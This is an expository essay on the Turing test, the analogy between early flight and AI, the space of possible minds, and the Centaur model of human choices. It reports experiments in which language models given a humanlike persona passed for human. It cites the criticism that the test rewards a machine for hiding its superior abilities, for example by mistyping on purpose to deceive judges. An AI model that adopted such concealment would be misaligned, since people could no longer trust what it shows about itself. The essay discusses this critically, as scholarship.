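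The interrogator can also ask for ratings of invented names. "Flugblogs" is a terrible name for a breakfast cereal, perhaps because it calls up "ugh" and "blob". "Flugly" suits a teddy bear, because it sounds like "cuddly" and "snugly", but not a glamorous film star. Questions can use ordinary words too, such as how good dry leaves are as a hiding place. French thinks that nobody could ban such questions, since any serious test of analogy or categorisation draws on the same associations. He imagines a person with eyes on their knees, who would experience bicycles, trousers and crowded hallways differently. The test could expose this person, although eye position has no essential connection to intelligence.

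Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, replied that a computer could find the associations in text. He used a search engine covering about 350 million web pages. For "Flugly", he counted how often a word beginning with "Flu" appeared within ten words of "actress", "accountant" or "bear", on pages that also contained "glamorous", "movie" or "teddy" respectively. He fixed the formulas before searching and allowed himself one attempt per question. He converted the lowest share to a rating of 1 and the highest to 10.

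| Name for | Pages with a "Flu" word nearby | All matching pages | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A glamorous actress | 1 | 12,216 | 1 |
| An accountant in a film | 4 | 21,682 | 2 |
| A teddy bear | 421 | 508,833 | 10 |

The order matches French's judgement. The single page for the actress was about an advertising campaign by milk processors, and the matching word was "Fluid". Banana peels got 1 as musical instruments, radios got 4 and coconut shells got 10.

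Turney's evidence is thin. He checked the answers with only an informal survey, and two of his five ratings of smells, for a wet bath towel and a hospital corridor, were default values because the search found nothing relevant. He also did not attempt the word-recognition task, for which a machine would have to imitate human reaction times. But French had claimed that a machine without a body could not give humanlike answers, and even a few good ones count against that claim. A computer can learn that fresh bread smells nice from the descriptions of people who have smelled it. Today's language models learn much richer patterns from far more text, so there is more reason now than in 2001 to expect good answers from a machine without a body.

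French (2012) later granted that large collections of data would let machines answer questions about human feelings that had once seemed beyond them, but he still expected no machine to pass the test in the foreseeable future. In one of his new questions, the players put their palms together, fold down their middle fingers until the knuckles touch, and try to part each remaining pair of fingers. The ring fingers will not separate. A machine could learn this fact by reading about it, but French thought there were thousands more like it. He considered such facts irrelevant to intelligence and recommended abandoning the test. Turney agreed that the test was too strong, since an alien intellect would be bound to fail it.

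### Turing tests of language models

The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen have run several Turing tests on language models. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), they found that the best version of GPT-4 passed for human in 49.7 per cent of its games, compared with 66 per cent for real people. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) reports a controlled experiment in which each interrogator talked to one partner, either a person or a machine. GPT-4 passed for human 54 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for people.

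Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, used a design closer to Turing's, in which the interrogator questions a person and a machine at the same time and must pick the human. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, describes the set-up. The participants were 126 students and 158 people recruited online, and each conversation lasted five minutes. One prompt told the model only that it was in a Turing test. A longer "persona" prompt told it to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang. A replication with another 205 people used 15-minute conversations.

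The experiments included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that matches keywords and rearranges the user's words, as a control. If interrogators had mistaken even ELIZA for a person half the time, the results for the other systems would have meant little.

| System | Prompt | Minutes | Chosen as the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 5 | 73% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | Persona | 5 | 56% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | No persona | 5 | 38% |
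| GPT-4.5 | No persona | 5 | 36% |
| ELIZA | None | 5 | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No persona | 5 | 21% |
| GPT-5 | Persona | 15 | 59% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | Persona | 15 | 56% |
| ELIZA | None | 15 | 17% |

Turing in effect predicted that a machine would win at least 30 per cent of five-minute games. GPT-4.5 and LLaMA did this even without a persona, about 25 years later than he expected.

If interrogators could not tell GPT-4.5 from a human, they would have judged each to be the human about half the time. They chose GPT-4.5 73 per cent of the time, so an interrogator who reversed every verdict would have been right that often. The model was therefore distinguishable from the humans. Interrogators evidently noticed differences in its conversation but misread them, and it matched their expectations of a person better than real people did.

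AI judges can do better than the human interrogators did with the same conversations. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems 557 pairs of transcripts from the five-minute experiments and asked them to pick the human in each pair. The interrogators were right in 54.6 per cent of these pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 in 77.9 per cent, and GPTZero, a commercial detector that measures how predictable the wording is, in 89.4 per cent. The persona prompt reduced Claude's accuracy from 95.8 to 59.0 per cent but barely affected GPTZero's. GPTZero did badly on ELIZA, which Claude identified every time. The best judges are newer than the models they were judging, so they may have seen text from those models in training.

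People also do better in some other settings. In the group chats of *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people told AI systems from humans with 72 per cent accuracy, and the systems' messages were on average more than three times as long as the humans'. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports about 73 per cent accuracy for people judging spoken dialogues. These results are compatible with Jones and Bergen's because the systems, instructions and tasks were different, and changing only the instructions had doubled GPT-4.5's success rate.

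### What a pass shows

GPT-4o did slightly worse than ELIZA in the five-minute games, as GPT-3.5 had in 2023, scoring 20 per cent to ELIZA's 22. Differences this small may be chance. But GPT-4o can translate, write programs and explain chemistry, while ELIZA can do none of these, so a good measure of general ability would rank GPT-4o far above ELIZA.

Interrogators mostly looked for things other than intelligence. In 2023, Jones and Bergen found that 35 per cent of the reasons interrogators gave for their verdicts concerned linguistic style, and 27 per cent concerned social and emotional traits. According to Dolan, most interrogators in the later experiments made small talk, and they took typing errors and gaps in knowledge as signs of a human. Bergen now thinks the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

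Whether the machine's inner workings matter depends on what we want to infer from its passing the test. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, a machine that could do everything people do in conversation would have a great deal of it, however it worked inside. Its inner workings matter more when we want to infer abilities that the conversation did not test. As with exam scores, a machine that passes may lack abilities that people who pass usually have. For example, we would expect a stranger to remember a 15-minute conversation the next week. GPT-5 passed for human in most of its 15-minute games, but it scored zero for storing long-term memories in Hendrycks and colleagues' assessment.

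Whitby (1997) argues in *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley* that passing the Turing test is neither sufficient nor necessary for intelligence. If it were necessary, he says, we would be willing to judge people by it. The experiments support him on this point, since the humans who played against GPT-4.5 with its persona lost 73 per cent of the time and nobody would conclude that they were unintelligent.

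### Hayes and Ford's criticisms

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, the AI researchers Hayes and Ford (1995) objected to the test both as an experiment and as a goal for their field. One of their complaints is that it cannot measure partial progress, because a player who is unconvincing in a tenth of what he says will almost always lose. Suppose that a conversation has 20 answers, that each is independently convincing or not, and that one unconvincing answer gives the player away. A machine that is unconvincing in half its answers passes about once in a million games. Reducing that share to a tenth, which is most of the possible improvement, raises its pass rate to only 12 per cent. Reducing it further to one in a hundred raises the rate to 82 per cent.

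Modern results are more graded than this, since interrogators forgive some slips and researchers can average over many games. Jones and Bergen's percentages measure partial success at passing for human, but the scores of ELIZA and GPT-4o show that they don't measure partial progress towards intelligence.

Hayes and Ford also point out that a pass may mean only that the judge failed to ask the right questions. The standard changes as people get used to machines. ELIZA once seemed quite human, but judges in the Loebner competition, a Turing test contest, later recognised programs as machines at the first hint that they resembled ELIZA. Some of those judges also mistook a woman for a machine because she wrote long, polished and informative paragraphs.

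Hayes and Ford's criticism that matters most for superhuman AI is that the Turing test rewards a machine for hiding what it does better than people. One Loebner winner sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then went back and corrected it at human typing speed. Hayes and Ford say the test calls for "an artificial con artist" instead of an artificial intelligence, and they compare such disguises to gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane. A machine far better than people at arithmetic, recall and writing would have to hide all three abilities, and its score could show at most that it had hidden them.

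### The case for open-ended questioning

The test's defenders can reply that these faults arise mainly in short games with untrained judges. Developers can prepare for a benchmark's questions, but an interrogator can choose any subject, follow up on a vague answer, or teach the player a new game and see how well it plays. French himself called the test a very powerful way of probing humanlike cognition, and his interrogator polls people in advance and asks 50 to 100 rating questions. A machine that passed a week of questioning by experts, in which it had to learn new skills and remember earlier conversations, would have shown a wide range of abilities even if it worked nothing like a brain.

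This is a good reason to keep the questioning, but it does not require the machine to pretend to be human. French said in 2012 that he would be happy for a machine to announce that it was a computer and then discuss romantic poetry or the financial crisis. Judges could then give it credit for doing a sum correctly and instantly. But they would have to decide what makes an answer good and how much the poetry should count relative to the sum, which Turing's interrogator never has to do.

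## The comparison with early flying machines

French's parable of the seagull is fiction, but other writers make a similar point with the real history of aviation. They usually say that inventors failed for centuries because they copied birds, and succeeded once they studied the principles of flight instead. They conclude that AI researchers should stop copying people. This account omits how closely the Wright brothers watched birds, and its lesson applies to AI only if intelligence is enough like flight.

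### From flapping wings to gliders

In the fifteenth century, Leonardo da Vinci sketched a machine with wings that the pilot would flap by muscle power. Nobody in his time built one that flew. Inventors kept trying, and according to *Flap like a bat* (2026), the ornithopters (flapping-wing aircraft) of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries were large, inefficient and incapable of long flight. Hayes and Ford found a textbook on aeroplane design from as late as 1911 that included flapping wings.

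A bird's wings both hold it up and drive it forward. The English engineer George Cayley separated these two jobs. In 1799 he drew a craft with a fixed wing for lift, a tail for steering, and paddles for propulsion, and he developed the idea in a three-part paper ten years later. *The Achievement of Flight*, a chapter of a NASA history, begins its account with that paper. Separating the two jobs let inventors work on the wing before anyone had a suitable engine.

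Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, built gliders with birdlike wings and balanced them by swinging his body. He spent years studying birds and measuring the lift of flat and curved surfaces, and in 1889 he published a book whose title translates as *Birdflight as the Basis of Aviation*. According to the Library of Congress exhibition *The Wrights*, he was the first to demonstrate that air could support a man in flight. He died after a crash in 1896.

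Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, flew unmanned steam-driven models more than half a mile in 1896. But his full-size aircraft fell into the Potomac twice in late 1903, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew. Its engine produced about 52 horsepower, compared with about 12 for the Wrights' engine, which weighed roughly as much.

### What the Wrights took from birds

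Wilbur Wright said Lilienthal's death first drew his attention to flight. The only serious books he and his brother Orville could find at the time were by Étienne-Jules Marey, on how birds fly, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Experiments of 1899*. The brothers later read Lilienthal, Langley and the engineer Octave Chanute. They concluded that earlier pilots had failed because they could not balance and control their machines, according to the Commission's *The Wright Brothers' 1900 Kite and Glider Experiments*.

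Wilbur made the same argument in a 1901 lecture, *Some Aeronautical Experiments*. He said that a machine weighing 8,000 pounds had lifted itself off the ground nearly eight years earlier, but it failed because nobody could balance or steer it. He added that people who watch a bird suppose it has nothing to think about except flapping, when flapping is "a very small part of its mental labor".

In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, a letter of 13 May 1900 that Smithsonian Education reproduces in part, Wilbur had described how birds keep their balance. He believed that when a gust tips a buzzard over, the bird rights itself by twisting its wing tips. If the right tip's rear edge turns up and the left tip's turns down, the right wing loses lift and the left wing gains it, so the bird rolls to the right. He also wrote that people could more reasonably hope to match birds in knowledge than to match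 the perfection of nature's machinery.

The Wrights' 1900 glider used this method. *Summing Up 1900 Experiments* describes how they braced the wings so that the surfaces could still twist, which let the pilot keep the glider level from side to side. But the letter doesn't prove that they got the idea from buzzards. They had thought of it by June 1899, and the National Academy of Sciences memoir of Orville (2024) describes a test of warped wings that came before the first glider. Late in life, Orville wrote that he could not think of anything they had first learned from birds. He said they worked out a principle and then watched birds to see whether the birds used it too. Wilbur's letter, written much nearer the time, cites his observation of buzzards as the reason for his belief about how they balance.

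The brothers also used birds to test a rival method of balancing. Many inventors set the wings in a shallow V, called a dihedral, so that an aircraft would level itself. In *Observations on Soaring* (Wright, 1900), Wilbur noted that buzzards, which hold their wings in a V, have more trouble balancing in strong winds than eagles and hawks, which hold theirs level. He concluded that the V helps only in still air. He had many birds to compare, since another of his letters to Chanute estimates that at least a hundred buzzards, eagles, ospreys and hawks lived within half a mile of the brothers' camp at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. The Wrights' own account, *The Early History of the Airplane*, reports that the V worked in theory but had serious defects in practice.

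Other parts of the glider had no counterpart in birds. The Wrights put a rudder in front of the wings to control the glider's pitch, and left off the tail. Wilbur told Chanute that they never needed to balance it by shifting their bodies, which was Lilienthal's method.

The glider's performance also differed from what published data had led the brothers to expect. Engineers of the time calculated lift with a formula like this:

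*L* = *k* × *S* × *V*² × *C*

Here *L* is the lift in pounds, *S* is the area of the wings in square feet, *V* is the airspeed in miles per hour, *C* is a number measured for each wing shape and angle, and *k* is a constant for air. The usual value of *k* was 0.005, but the Wrights concluded that it should be about 0.0033. For wings of 200 square feet at 20 miles per hour with a *C* of 0.5, the old value gives 200 pounds of lift and the new one 132. A designer who trusted the old value would build a glider too small to carry its pilot.

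In late 1901, the Wrights built a small wind tunnel and used it to measure *C* for many model wings. In a letter described by the Shapell Manuscript Foundation, Orville later credited their "laboratory work" with making the first powered aircraft possible. On 17 December 1903, the brothers made four powered flights, the longest lasting just under a minute.

### Hayes and Ford's version of the history

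Hayes and Ford are right that the Wrights worked on lift, balance and power as separate problems and that the resulting aircraft looked little like a bird. But several of their details are wrong or misleading. They date Lilienthal's gliding experiments to 1880, but he made his first glides in 1891. *The Wright Brothers*, an older history, also puts his success nearly ten years before Wilbur's 1901 lecture. Hayes and Ford include launch catapults among the "unnatural devices" with which the Wrights solved their problems. But Orville telegraphed home in 1903 that the flights had started from level ground with engine power alone, and the brothers did not use a catapult until 1904.

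Hayes and Ford's claim that nobody discovered the airfoil in nature is also doubtful. An airfoil is the curved cross-section that makes a wing efficient, and they think real bird wings are too complex and flexible to suggest it. But Lilienthal had argued from the wings of birds that a slightly curved surface lifts better than a flat one. The idea of testing curved surfaces came from birds, though it took experiments to show how much better they were.

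The biggest problem with the comparison is the claim that progress came when inventors stopped trying to imitate nature. Lilienthal's gliders imitated birds and flew, and his example drew Wilbur Wright into the subject. The Wrights gave up resemblance as a goal but kept using birds as evidence. Later designers replaced wing-warping, the most birdlike part of the Wrights' design, with ailerons. These are hinged flaps on a rigid wing, and they work on the same principle of giving one wing more lift than the other.

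### What writers on AI have drawn from it

Armer already used the comparison in *Attitudes toward Intelligent Machines*, where he argued that inventors needed to understand lift but did not need to build machines that flapped. Many students have since read it in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Russell and Norvig write that people achieved artificial flight when the Wrights and others stopped imitating birds and learned about aerodynamics, and they joke that aeronautical engineers do not aim to build machines that could fool pigeons.

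Some authors think the important part of the comparison is aerodynamics itself. Yazdani and Whitby (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used the comparison against the philosopher John Searle, who denied that running a program could be enough for a mind. They wanted general laws of intelligence that would apply to people and machines alike, as the laws of aerodynamics apply to birds and aircraft. Ten years later, Whitby was still asking for an account of intelligence that mentions neither people nor machines. He used an example from flight to show how such an account could improve our understanding of nature. When a glider pilot first soared on a column of warm rising air in 1928, many biologists still believed that birds soared because the sun heated the air inside their hollow bones.

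Hayes and Ford use the comparison to question what AI is for. They argue that people wanted aircraft to carry them, not to replace pigeons, and that there is no shortage of human minds either. They would rather have machines that extend our abilities, as hydraulic power extends our muscles. Whitby draws a similar conclusion and notes that some uses of artificial flight, such as bringing a spacecraft back through the atmosphere, have no natural counterpart.

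Kelly goes further on The Technium, where he calls a propeller attached to a wide fixed wing "alien flying" because it was unknown in biology, and predicts that we will also invent ways of thinking that do not exist in nature. He thinks AI's main value will lie in these differences, and that it is therefore misleading to call AI smarter than us. That conclusion doesn't follow from the comparison, because an airliner flies in an alien way and is also much faster than any bird.

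### The argument in three premises

Most of these authors rely on some version of the following argument:

1. Birds were the only example of flight that inventors had.
2. Machines flew once their builders looked for principles instead of resemblance.
3. Intelligence is like flight in this respect.

The conclusion is that intelligent machines need not resemble human minds, and that trying to make them do so will probably hold researchers back.

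Birds were not the only example of flight that inventors had. Bats and insects also fly, people had flown kites for centuries, and balloons had carried passengers since 1783. Kites were especially useful because they showed that a surface with no moving parts could lift a weight. The Wrights tested wing-warping on a kite before they built a glider, and they first flew their 1900 glider as a kite.

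Hayes and Ford say that people were likewise the only examples of cognition when Turing was writing, but also that dogs plainly have it. Researchers can therefore compare several kinds of animal mind, as Wilbur compared hawks with buzzards. But humans were the only natural example of abilities such as writing proofs or making plans for the next decade, so it was harder to tell which features of the human mind were essential to them.

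The premise about principles is true if "principles" includes measured regularities. The Wrights had no complete theory of why a wing produces lift, but they had a formula, a table of measurements and a good understanding of control. The Montgolfier brothers needed even less to build the first balloon that carried people. They thought smoke lifted it, but it was the hot air. A wrong theory can be good enough to build something that works, though a better theory makes the invention easier to improve.

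Flapping has also proved useful for some purposes. Whitby wrote in 1997 that nobody knew how to build a practical ornithopter and that this didn't really matter. *Biological Engineering* (2025) reports that fixed-wing aircraft still have limited ability to hover and manoeuvre, and that small flapping machines now perform better in precision and energy efficiency. Copying the wing stroke may therefore be a good way to build tiny aircraft that can hover, even though it worked poorly for carrying people.

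### Kokotajlo and engine power

In the 2021 essay *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses the same history to discuss how soon powerful AI might arrive. He argues that the main obstacle to powered flight was the weight of engines. He and an assistant collected data on engines from before and after 1900, and found that people achieved powered flight at about the time engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. In his view, insight and experiment determined who flew first but not the decade in which it happened.

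The physics helps to explain why power can replace some insight. The power an aircraft needs in level flight is its weight times its speed, divided by its lift-to-drag ratio, a measure of the design's efficiency. An aircraft that weighs 3,000 newtons (about 300 kilograms) and flies at 14 metres per second with a ratio of 7 needs 6 kilowatts, or about 8 horsepower. A worse design with a ratio of 3.5 needs about 16 horsepower, but an inventor with a strong enough engine could still use it.

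But more power does not directly solve the problem of balance. Langley's engine had over four times as much power as the Wrights' for about the same weight, and his aircraft failed. Kokotajlo anticipates this objection. He claims only that more power makes working designs easier to find, not that it makes a bad design work. If engines were 100 times more powerful for their weight, he says, an inventor could use very simple and inefficient designs, such as a craft with rotors at each end and a small propeller for steering.

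Wilbur's lecture suggests that much work remained after engines became adequate. If the 8,000-pound machine had enough power, controlled flight took about ten more years. This is longer than the "few years" that an optimistic character in Kokotajlo's essay allows for working out the details, but short compared with the centuries people had spent trying to fly.

Kokotajlo suggests that in AI, the size of a neural network and the length of its training correspond to engine power. He discusses the milestone of training a network as large as a human brain for as long as a human lifetime. He considers flight only weak evidence that powerful AI will follow soon after that milestone. One success is little evidence of how often this pattern holds, and he would like to see a study of other inventions with natural counterparts.

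Kokotajlo's main conclusion is more modest and better supported. It answers the common argument that powerful AI must be far off because brains are complex, efficient and poorly understood. He argues that evolution would have produced complex, efficient brains even if a much simpler design could do the same work with ten times as many neurons. A brain ten times larger would need far more energy and make birth harder, so evolution favored compact brains for reasons that don't apply to engineers. Aircraft, likewise, are useful even though they use much more energy than birds.

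Anyone who uses a feature of the brain as evidence that AI is difficult would therefore have to show that machines need the feature and that engineers will not find it soon. Kokotajlo thinks someone could make a reasonable case of this kind about learning from little data. He suspects that someone in 1895 could have made equally plausible cases about energy efficiency and control in flight. Aircraft turned out not to need a bird's energy efficiency. They did need control, but the Wrights achieved it within a few years.

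### Whether intelligence is like flight

The builders of flying machines knew roughly what success would look like. Orville's telegram gave the starting conditions, the wind, the average speed and the length of the longest flight, all of which anyone on the beach could have checked. There were still borderline cases, such as the 8,000-pound machine, which had left the ground but counts as having flown only if the definition doesn't require control. Such doubts stopped mattering as flights got longer. In 1905 the Wrights stayed in the air for more than half an hour, which is flight by any reasonable definition.

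Intelligence has no test as clear as the one for flight, because researchers disagree about which tasks to include and how to weight them. The comparison is much closer for single tasks. Developers can check whether a program has proved a theorem, and they can improve the program without agreeing on a definition of intelligence, just as the Wrights could improve a wing without defining a perfect bird.

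Researchers also disagree about whether AI has anything like aerodynamics. Hayes and Ford thought the theory of computation already had this role, since it applies to both nerve cells and electronic circuits. But that theory mostly concerns what a machine can compute and how much time and memory it needs, and it does not identify which programs will be intelligent. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence is defined without reference to people or machines, as Whitby wanted, but nobody can calculate it exactly, and its rankings depend on the choice of reference machine.

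Developers of language models do have measured regularities. For example, a model's errors in predicting text fall fairly smoothly as its size, data and computing power increase. Like the Wrights' tables, these trends predict results without fully explaining them. But the tables helped the Wrights work out what they wanted to know, which was whether an aircraft would lift its pilot. A fall in text-prediction errors does not by itself show whether a model will be able to run a laboratory.

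Language models also learn by a form of copying that has no close counterpart in early aviation. Leonardo copied the mechanism of a bird, but nobody built a machine that learned to fly from millions of recordings of birds. In an October 2025 interview quoted by Willison, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and one of OpenAI's founders, said that developers train models by "imitation of humans" and on the data that people have put on the internet, not by evolution. He calls the results ghosts rather than animals. Still, he thought it possible that ghosts are to animals what planes are to birds, according to a post that lnebres quotes in *speaking with ghosts*.

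This seriously weakens the argument from aviation that imitating people holds AI back. Whitby wrote that research on imitating human performance did not seem to have been very productive. But the most general AI systems so far began by learning to predict what people write. Developers then train them further, often by rewarding correct answers, so imitation is only part of the method, but it has evidently been productive. The history of aviation is about copying a natural mechanism. It offers little guidance about learning from what such a mechanism produces, as these systems do from human writing.

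Researchers still disagree about whether to copy biological mechanisms. *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation* (2026) describes the human brain as only one evolved solution, and recommends that engineers reproduce the computations that living things need instead of the neural machinery that performs them. Ailerons similarly do the job of a twisting wing tip with different parts. But *Biological Engineering* reports that adding features of real nerve cells to artificial networks reduces the computation needed to solve a problem, so copying may be useful even if it is unnecessary.

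### Planes and analogies

Yudkowsky objects to any argument from resemblance. In an essay on Read the Sequences, he says that a plane of a given design would fly just as well if birds had never existed, and planes "are not kept aloft by analogies". If someone promises that an AI will do something because people do it, he wants them to explain how the AI works without mentioning people.

In *Failure by Analogy*, Yudkowsky applies this to neural networks. Some people expected them to be intelligent because brains are made of neurons, but he argues that the resemblance is superficial and that nobody had shown it was in the part that matters. The Wrights, by contrast, calculated that their aircraft would fly. He says they looked at birds, but he is fairly confident that their final calculations did not mention them.

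Neural networks have since become the basis of the most capable AI systems. Their success shows that a loose resemblance can be worth investigating, but it does not make the original inference valid, because a weak argument can have a true conclusion. A commenter on the essay called analogies "great guess generators", and the Wrights' work fits this description. Watching buzzards may have given the brothers a way to balance, or at least supported one, but only trials with a kite and gliders could show that it worked for an aircraft. Calculations needed testing too, since the published figures had misled the brothers about their first glider.

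The warning applies equally to people who argue from aircraft to AI. Planes fly without flapping their wings, but that does not show that intelligent machines can do without emotions, bodies or anything else that people have. A claim that they can do without any of these needs evidence about intelligence.

### Resemblance and the single scale

The history of flight suggests that a machine can do the same job as something in nature, or do it better, without resembling it. Jets fly without feathers or flapping. This proves the point only for flight, but it is a reason to take the possibility seriously for intelligence. Intelligent machines may still turn out to resemble us, because a humanlike design could be the easiest to build even if it isn't necessary.

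The comparison gives mixed support to a different conclusion, that intelligence has no single scale. Hayes and Ford point out that aeroplanes fly at three times the speed of sound, miles above the clouds, but they doubt that one will ever land on a tree branch or scoop a swimming fish from the ocean. Neither the aeroplane nor the bird is better at all of these skills, so whether a jet is a better flyer than a sparrow depends on what one wants a flyer to do.

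Guzey parodies one way of choosing the list. His imagined critic insists that a "general flight" machine must do what natural flyers do, and dismisses speed and height as mere benchmarks. By this standard, planes fail to match even a cuckoo chick, and none can stay as steady as a hummingbird in violent turbulence. The joke works because we know planes are extremely useful. But a list of only speed, height and load would be just as one-sided, since it would rank every hummingbird near the bottom.

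Aircraft fly much faster and higher than birds and carry much more, so an airliner ranks above any bird for carrying people across an ocean under every sensible weighting of these abilities. "Better than birds" can therefore have a clear meaning even without a single scale for all flying.

Aircraft as a class can also do more than any one aircraft. In 2021, engineers at Stanford University fitted a small drone with legs modelled on a falcon's, and it landed on branches. No single machine can both do that and carry 300 passengers. Kelly likewise expects that no single artificial mind will be able to do everything that artificial minds can do as a class.

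His case is weaker for software than for aircraft. Legs add weight to an aircraft, and one big enough for 300 passengers would break any branch it landed on. A chatbot that is given access to a chess program still writes as well as before, and the extra program takes up very little memory. Some abilities may be much harder to combine, but the reasons would have to come from how minds work, not from the physics of flight.

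## How humanlike machine intelligence should be expected to be

The comparison with aircraft suggests that unfamiliar machine minds are possible, but it doesn't show how likely they are. A common argument for expecting them is that human minds fill only a small part of the range of all possible minds, so machine minds will probably lie somewhere else in it.

### The range of possible minds

The philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed in *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (1984) that researchers should map the many ways people, animals and machines can differ, instead of looking for one boundary between things with minds and things without. In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008), Yudkowsky drew human minds as a tiny dot in the vast space of possible minds. He noted that a trillion bits can specify 2^1,000,000,000,000 designs, so a claim about every possible mind has that many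 chances to be false. In *Conscious Exotica* (2016), the AI researcher Murray Shanahan plotted real and imaginary beings by how humanlike they are and by their capacity for consciousness. His chart allows for minds that are conscious but utterly unlike ours.

On The Technium, Kelly lists possible kinds of minds, starting with one like ours but faster, which he calls the easiest to imagine. Others include a hive of smart minds that does not know it is a hive, a mind that never forgets anything, and a mind so slow that faster minds would not notice it.

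The range of possible minds may well be vast and the human part of it small, but that makes machine minds likely to be unlike ours only if developers choose designs more or less at random. For comparison, there are about 10^143 ways to fill 100 spaces with letters and blanks. If English carries about one bit of information per letter, as the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated, only about 10^30 of these are plausible English. Yet almost any 100 characters from an English library are English, because people wrote them to be read.

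Developers train language models on human writing, which contains a great deal of information about how people think. A model predicting the next line of a quarrel will do better if it represents what angry people want. But this training rewards correct predictions regardless of how the model makes them, and later training can reward correct answers that no person would have found.

The purposes people have for machine intelligence also make it humanlike in some ways and not in others. A system that drafts letters has to interpret requests as people mean them. But customers also pay for machines that do what people can't, such as arithmetic at the speed of a calculator.

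Machines also have to deal with the same world as people, so they may arrive at similar solutions. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare this to convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same useful adaptation. They add that the details can differ enormously, so the results differ when conditions change.

The size of the range is therefore a good reason not to assume that a machine will have a feature just because every person has it. It is less useful for predicting how humanlike machines will be, which requires looking at how developers build them and what the resulting systems are like.

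### Outward and inward likeness

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence familiar to the degree that it thinks like us, and strange to the degree that it doesn't. They call a system outwardly familiar if it acts like us in tasks that require intelligence, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same underlying mechanisms. A clock with hands and a digital clock show the same time using different mechanisms, so they are alike outwardly but not inwardly. A machine that passes the Turing test is outwardly familiar in conversation.

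How familiar an intelligence seems also depends on who is judging it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that a typical member of a rich industrial society will find a neighbour's intelligence more familiar than a hunter-gatherer's. They think dogs are more familiar to us than octopuses in most respects, and that AI is stranger than either. An octopus at least has a body and has to find food and a mate, while AI has no such needs and gets its goals from its makers.

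That ranking is open to the same objection that Chilson and Schwitzgebel raise against a single scale of intelligence. An octopus shares our need to eat and a language model shares our ability to discuss a novel, but neither shares both. Which of them is more like us overall depends on how much weight we give conversation relative to appetite, so asking about one kind of likeness at a time is more informative.

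### A model of human choices

The Centaur model is an ambitious test of how closely a machine's behaviour can resemble people's. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team built it by further training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments. The transcripts cover about 10.7 million choices by some 60,000 people, in tasks such as choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. The team added parameters equal to only 0.15 per cent of the original number and trained them to predict what the participants did.

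At each step, Centaur reads what a participant has seen and done so far and gives a probability to every possible next choice. The table shows the typical probability (a geometric average) that each model gave to the choice the person made. Psychologists had designed the cognitive models for particular kinds of task. Llama is the original model, without Centaur's extra training.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
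|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in the same experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A known task with a new cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training | 19% | 15% | None available |

Centaur's advantage is moderate on new participants, but it extends to tasks that were not in its training data. It also shared at least one human weakness. In a study of simple economic games, people predicted other people's choices more accurately than they predicted an artificial player's. Centaur did too, with 64 per cent accuracy for people and 35 per cent for the artificial player.

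Predicting someone's next choice is easier than behaving like that person. Suppose that a player chooses the left slot machine for 50 turns, notices that it has stopped paying, and chooses the right one for the next 50. A rule that always predicts the same choice as last time will be correct on 98 of the 99 turns after the first. But a program that plays by this rule will never switch machines.

In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) therefore had Centaur play based only on its own earlier choices. In a task where the better option changed halfway, Centaur adapted weakly, and in some runs it kept choosing the old option to the end. Llama had predicted people's choices less well on this task but adapted more normally. On the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's training, players must discover a sorting rule and notice when it changes.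 Centaur made many more errors than people did, both by sticking to old rules and by abandoning correct ones.

Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play by itself in a slot-machine game called the horizon task. They report that it scored about as well as people (54.1 points to 52.8) and explored unfamiliar options to a similar degree. The game was designed to measure whether players explore more when they have more turns left, which people do. Namazova and colleagues used the same kind of game and found that Centaur did not show this effect. Two players can earn the same amount with different strategies, so a similar average score does not establish that Centaur plays the way people do.

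*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) tested whether Centaur used the instructions at all. It took the four tasks on which Centaur predicted people best and replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time. Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices better than the cognitive models did. By itself, this result is not very damaging to Centaur, because the transcript showed that the participants had not been answering "J" every time, so a good predictor would have discounted the order.

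In another test, whose result is harder to explain away, Liu and Ding removed everything except the sequence of choices, so that nothing showed what the task was. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on two of the four tasks, apparently because it had learned statistical patterns in how people's responses follow one another. But it did significantly better with the full original text, so those patterns do not account for all of its success.

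The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues looked for human limits in the model Centaur. According to a news report quoted in *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025), Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly remember about seven, and a prompt could make it give a reaction time of one millisecond. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh report that it either remembered a whole list or forgot all of it, whereas people usually forget parts. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues conclude that the model lacks the most basic constraints on human cognition.

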